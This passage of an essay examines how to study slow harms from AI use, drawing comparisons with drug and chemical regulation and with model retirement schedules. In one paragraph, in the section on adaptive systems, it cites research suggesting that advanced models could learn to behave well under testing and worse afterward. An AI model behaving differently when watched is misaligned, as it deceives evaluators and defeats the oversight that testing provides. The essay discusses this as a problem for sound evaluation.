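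The objection Li and colleagues take most seriously is that long studies would delay useful products. A two-year trial before release could keep a good diagnostic system from patients who need it now, and the developer might replace the model before the trial ends. Li and colleagues answer that the evidence required should depend on how the system is used. A tool for one isolated task needs little follow-up, while a companion or personal adviser needs evidence about sustained use. Meanwhile, developers could introduce safeguards that are easy to reverse.

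That answer is convincing for hosted models, because a company can release the product and run the study at the same time. Doctors accept the same arrangement when they prescribe a new drug whose long-term effects researchers are still monitoring. The arrangement works only if someone has decided in advance what result would lead the company to change or withdraw the product. Rismani and colleagues found that just 27 percent of the measures they reviewed had an explicit standard for interpreting results. Without one, a company could watch its users' unaided scores fall by a point a year and never have to act.

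The case for delaying release is stronger for an open-weight model, because studying people after release can lead to warnings for users, but the developer can't recall the model. To let people use the model in the meantime, the developer could offer a hosted version first, follow its users for some months, and then publish the weights.

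## Where does the comparison with drugs and chemicals fail?

Researchers keep studying a drug after patients start taking it because some harms take years to appear. They could follow AI users for the same reason, but AI differs from a drug in ways that make some delayed harms harder to detect and others easier to stop.

### Asbestos, forever chemicals and an FDA for AI

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, has compared AI with asbestos since at least 2019. At a medical conference that year, he said that AI turns up where nobody knowingly installed it, and that people may regret its latent effects once it is too hard to remove (Berkman Klein Center, *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?*, 2019). The Berkman Klein Center (2020) later reported that he applied the comparison to health care, as a warning about AI "done wrong". In The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* (2023),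 he calls himself an optimist and stresses how useful asbestos was.

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (Bogen, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison, between AI and PFAS, synthetic chemicals that manufacturers put into raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company suppressed the evidence. Fialuridine's early trials, by contrast, found nothing wrong. Publishing DuPont's results might have protected the public from PFAS, but a longer test would not have.

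Bogen mainly recommends applying the methods of environmental health regulation to AI. By the early 1980s, US agencies were reaching very different estimates of risk from the same studies. A 1983 report for the government, known as the Red Book, advised them to separate risk assessment (how large is the harm, and how sure are we?) from risk management (what should we do about it?). Bogen wants the same separation for AI, so that a company calling a model safe would have to show how much risk it found and how much it chose to accept.

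She admits the comparison is imperfect. The set of chemicals to regulate is fairly limited, whereas new AI models keep appearing and a small change to a model can affect its safety. Restricting a system that generates text also raises questions of free expression that don't arise with industrial chemicals.

Proposals to regulate AI as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines have mostly concerned faster harms. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) traces several, including one that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put to Congress in 2023. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that AI systems that might create vulnerabilities should be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). President Trump postponed a planned order later that month (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).

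The order Trump signed in June asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). That is less than half the time that passed before the first fialuridine patient went into liver failure. The process is also voluntary and concerns national security (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*).

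### A product that changes under the same name

The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this is much harder with AI, because people can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is then unclear which earlier results still apply.

Some models change without getting a new name. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in January 2026 the company reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers. It also reduced the "Extended" setting by mistake and took 25 days to restore it. Anyone running a trial with that setting during those days would have been testing a different product from the one they had chosen. OpenAI also made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on January 22 and more measured 19 days later.

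Few people may use any one version of an AI system for long enough to reveal a slow harm, so researchers have to combine results across versions. That is reasonable for lost skill, since a programmer who lets AI write code misses the practice whichever version writes it. It is riskier for emotional dependence, because attachment varied with the chatbot's warmth in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and warmth can change between versions.

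### No agreed unit of dose

Oncologists can limit a patient's lifetime dose of doxorubicin because they measure it in milligrams. AI use has no agreed unit. Researchers have counted hours, messages and requests for help, and a regulator who wanted to set a lifetime limit would not know which to choose.

A unit for measuring exposure would help, but we still would not know how much exposure is safe. Toxicologists often have data only from high doses and have to guess what happens at low ones. Bogen describes a long dispute over radiation. US rules have assumed that any dose adds a risk of cancer in proportion to its size, while critics argue that doses below some threshold do no harm.

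Suppose that 10 percent of people who use a chatbot for ten hours a day become dependent on it. If risk is proportional to use, 1 percent of people who use it for one hour a day will also become dependent, or 10,000 in every million. If there is no risk below two hours a day, none of them will. Kirk's survey of British adults found that light use is much more common than heavy use, but a trial of heavy users could not show which of these is true.

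### Systems that adapt to users and tests

A drug's chemistry is the same for everyone who takes it, but a chatbot with a memory can adjust to each person. Two people who spend the same number of hours with it may therefore have very different experiences. One person's exposure can also grow stronger over months without taking more time. Researchers who record only hours would miss both effects.

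Models may also behave differently during tests. Carpenter and Ezell cite research suggesting that training could encourage advanced models to behave well under test and worse afterward. This is a serious problem in tests for hidden traits, because the evidence is the model's own answers. It matters less in tests for people's lost skill, because a doctor's score without AI doesn't depend on whether the model recognized the trial.

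Drug testers also have a better idea of where to look. Many drugs can harm the liver, so researchers have developed standard ways to measure liver damage and estimate its likelihood. Even so, the early trials of fialuridine missed the damage it did to the liver. AI testers have no comparable list of the skills, relationships and institutions that AI is most likely to harm.

### Correcting a model for everyone

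The comparison makes AI look worse than it is in one respect, because a company can change or withdraw a model quickly. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. US doctors prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women for about 33 years, and doctors in some other countries did so for longer. If a company discovered that its chatbot was weakening users' friendships, it could change the chatbot for everyone within a day.

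But a company has to discover a problem before it can fix it. OpenAI could act quickly on o4-mini because the fault was visible in the model's outputs, whereas a user's lost skill is not. Withdrawing a model stops further exposure but doesn't undo existing harm, so a doctor who had lost skill would still need to practice. The company also can't correct copies of open-weight models that others hold. And a faulty update can reach millions of users in a day, while a new drug usually spreads more slowly as doctors begin to prescribe it.

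### When nearly everyone is exposed

Researchers need a comparison group of people who don't use AI, and in some professions such people are becoming hard to recruit. The evaluation group METR found that experienced programmers took 20 percent longer on their tasks when they used AI tools in early 2025. METR started a larger experiment that August, but many more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). METR judged the new results unreliable and likely to understate the benefit of AI.

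This problem could be worse in a study of lost skill, because the people who have lost the most skill may be the least willing to give up AI, and they would be missing from the results.

When everyone has been exposed to something, researchers can still compare people with high and low exposure, but this works less well for AI than for chemicals in drinking water. Exposure to PFAS is also widespread, through water supplies, and the chemicals are found in people's blood, yet scientists have linked them to cancer and weaker responses to vaccines. Few people choose how much of a chemical they swallow in their water, whereas people do choose how much to use AI, and heavy users may differ from light users in many other ways.

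### A two-year study of a one-year model

Few AI models last long enough for a two-year study. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives retirement dates for 11 Claude versions that have a date in their names, usually at or shortly before release. Only one of them, Claude Haiku 3, was available for two years on Anthropic's own platforms, and the median was 14 months. These are six of the 11:

| Version | Date in its name | Retirement date | Months available |
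|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 7, 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 19, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 |

OpenAI can retire a ChatGPT model before a long-term study of it ends. GPT-5 became the default on August 7, 2025 and left ChatGPT 190 days later, when a two-year study that began on launch day would still have had 18 months to run. The participants would probably have kept using ChatGPT, though, and OpenAI moves conversations from retired models to newer ones, so a person's exposure continues after the product has changed.

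Publication takes more time. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. For 42 percent, the model's retirement date fell before publication or within two years after it. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. Only three of the studies had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model. Iacono picked the studies for variety, so these figures may not be typical.

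The problem may be getting worse. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked scientists' use of 62 language models and measured how long each model's use stayed above half its peak. This period was 23 percent shorter with each later year of release. At that rate, it would halve in under three years. The calculation leaves out models whose use was still rising, and these may include some of the recent models that will last longest.

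Researchers can sometimes study the same version of a model for years. As of July 2026, more than two years after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI had set no date for withdrawing it from the service it sells to developers. Open-weight models are the easiest to study this way because researchers can store their own copies, though stored copies also prevent a recall. Kirk and colleagues used one such model, Llama.

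### When does a result carry over?

A study of a retired model is still useful if its result holds for the successor. Iacono suggests that claims about what AI can currently do may go out of date after one major release, while effects on people and institutions often change more slowly. This proposal is untested, and METR's experiments are a partial counterexample. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that AI was probably helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year before, though the evidence was very weak. The effect on the programmers depended on how good their tools were.

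A finding about delayed harm from one AI system should apply to its successor if the successor causes the harm in the same way. If doctors lose skill because AI finds adenomas for them, a better AI that does the same task should have a similar effect, and one that takes over more of the examination will probably have a larger one. A finding about emotional dependence should apply to a new chatbot that is about as warm as the old one, and researchers can measure warmth before recruiting anyone. A finding about a hidden trait is weak evidence about a successor trained from a different base model.

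Iacono also recommends a "sentinel bridge", in which researchers retest a successor on the few cases most likely to change the conclusion. For a slow harm, they could repeat the first month of a long study with the successor. If the early effects match, the later ones may well match too. But the successor could have a slow effect that its predecessor lacked, and a one-month comparison would miss it.

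### Does fast progress make long latencies irrelevant?

A harm that takes ten years to appear can still matter even if each model is obsolete within a year or two, because a person's exposure can continue from one model to the next. A student who began using AI for homework in 2023 keeps the same gaps in knowledge through every new model. Replacing the model removes the problem only if the problem is in the model, such as a hidden trait that the successor doesn't inherit.

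AI progress can also shorten the latency. In the burden model from the first section, with 1 percent clearing each week, harm began after 69 weeks. If better AI does twice as much of a person's work, the weekly exposure doubles and harm begins in the 29th week. At four times the exposure, it begins in the 14th week. A study lasting a few months could then detect the harm, but schools and employers would have less time to respond.

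Some delays cannot shrink much, because they depend on how long people take to grow up or learn a trade. If employers stopped hiring beginners, for example, a shortage of experts would still take years to appear. Employers who stop hiring beginners are in effect betting that AI will be able to do the experts' work by then.

### The cost of waiting

Anyone who compares AI with asbestos may be assuming the harm that researchers are supposed to be looking for. People remember asbestos and the drug DES because both caused harm. These cases show that delayed harm is possible, but not how often new technologies cause it. Most of the AI effects measured so far are small or uncertain.

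The comparison can also hide the harm done by delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) gives the example of propranolol, a beta blocker. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays in approving beta blockers led to thousands of deaths a year. It argues that regulators are too cautious because people blame them for a harmful drug but rarely notice the patients who died waiting for a good one. Delaying a general-purpose AI model could do even more harm, because it would hold back many uses at once.

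The Cato Institute adds that officials could use an approval process to punish companies they dislike, a particular risk when the product generates speech.

These arguments are strong against a two-year trial before every release, but much weaker against studying people who already use a product. Approval before release is also the part of drug regulation least suited to catching slow harm, and the FDA's record on later studies is poor. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies.

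Bogen recommends separating risk assessment from risk management, which partly answers the charge of presuming harm. Researchers can measure how much skill doctors lose without first deciding that hospitals should stop using AI. But measurement can also become an excuse for inaction. Bogen cites the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who warned that ever more refined risk estimates could be a permanent reason to delay action on harms people were already experiencing.

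The argument about beta blockers relies on trials that showed how much the drugs help, which let experts estimate how many people died waiting for them. To estimate the harm from delaying an AI system, people would need similar evidence about its long-term benefits. A study that follows users for two years could measure those benefits along with the harms.
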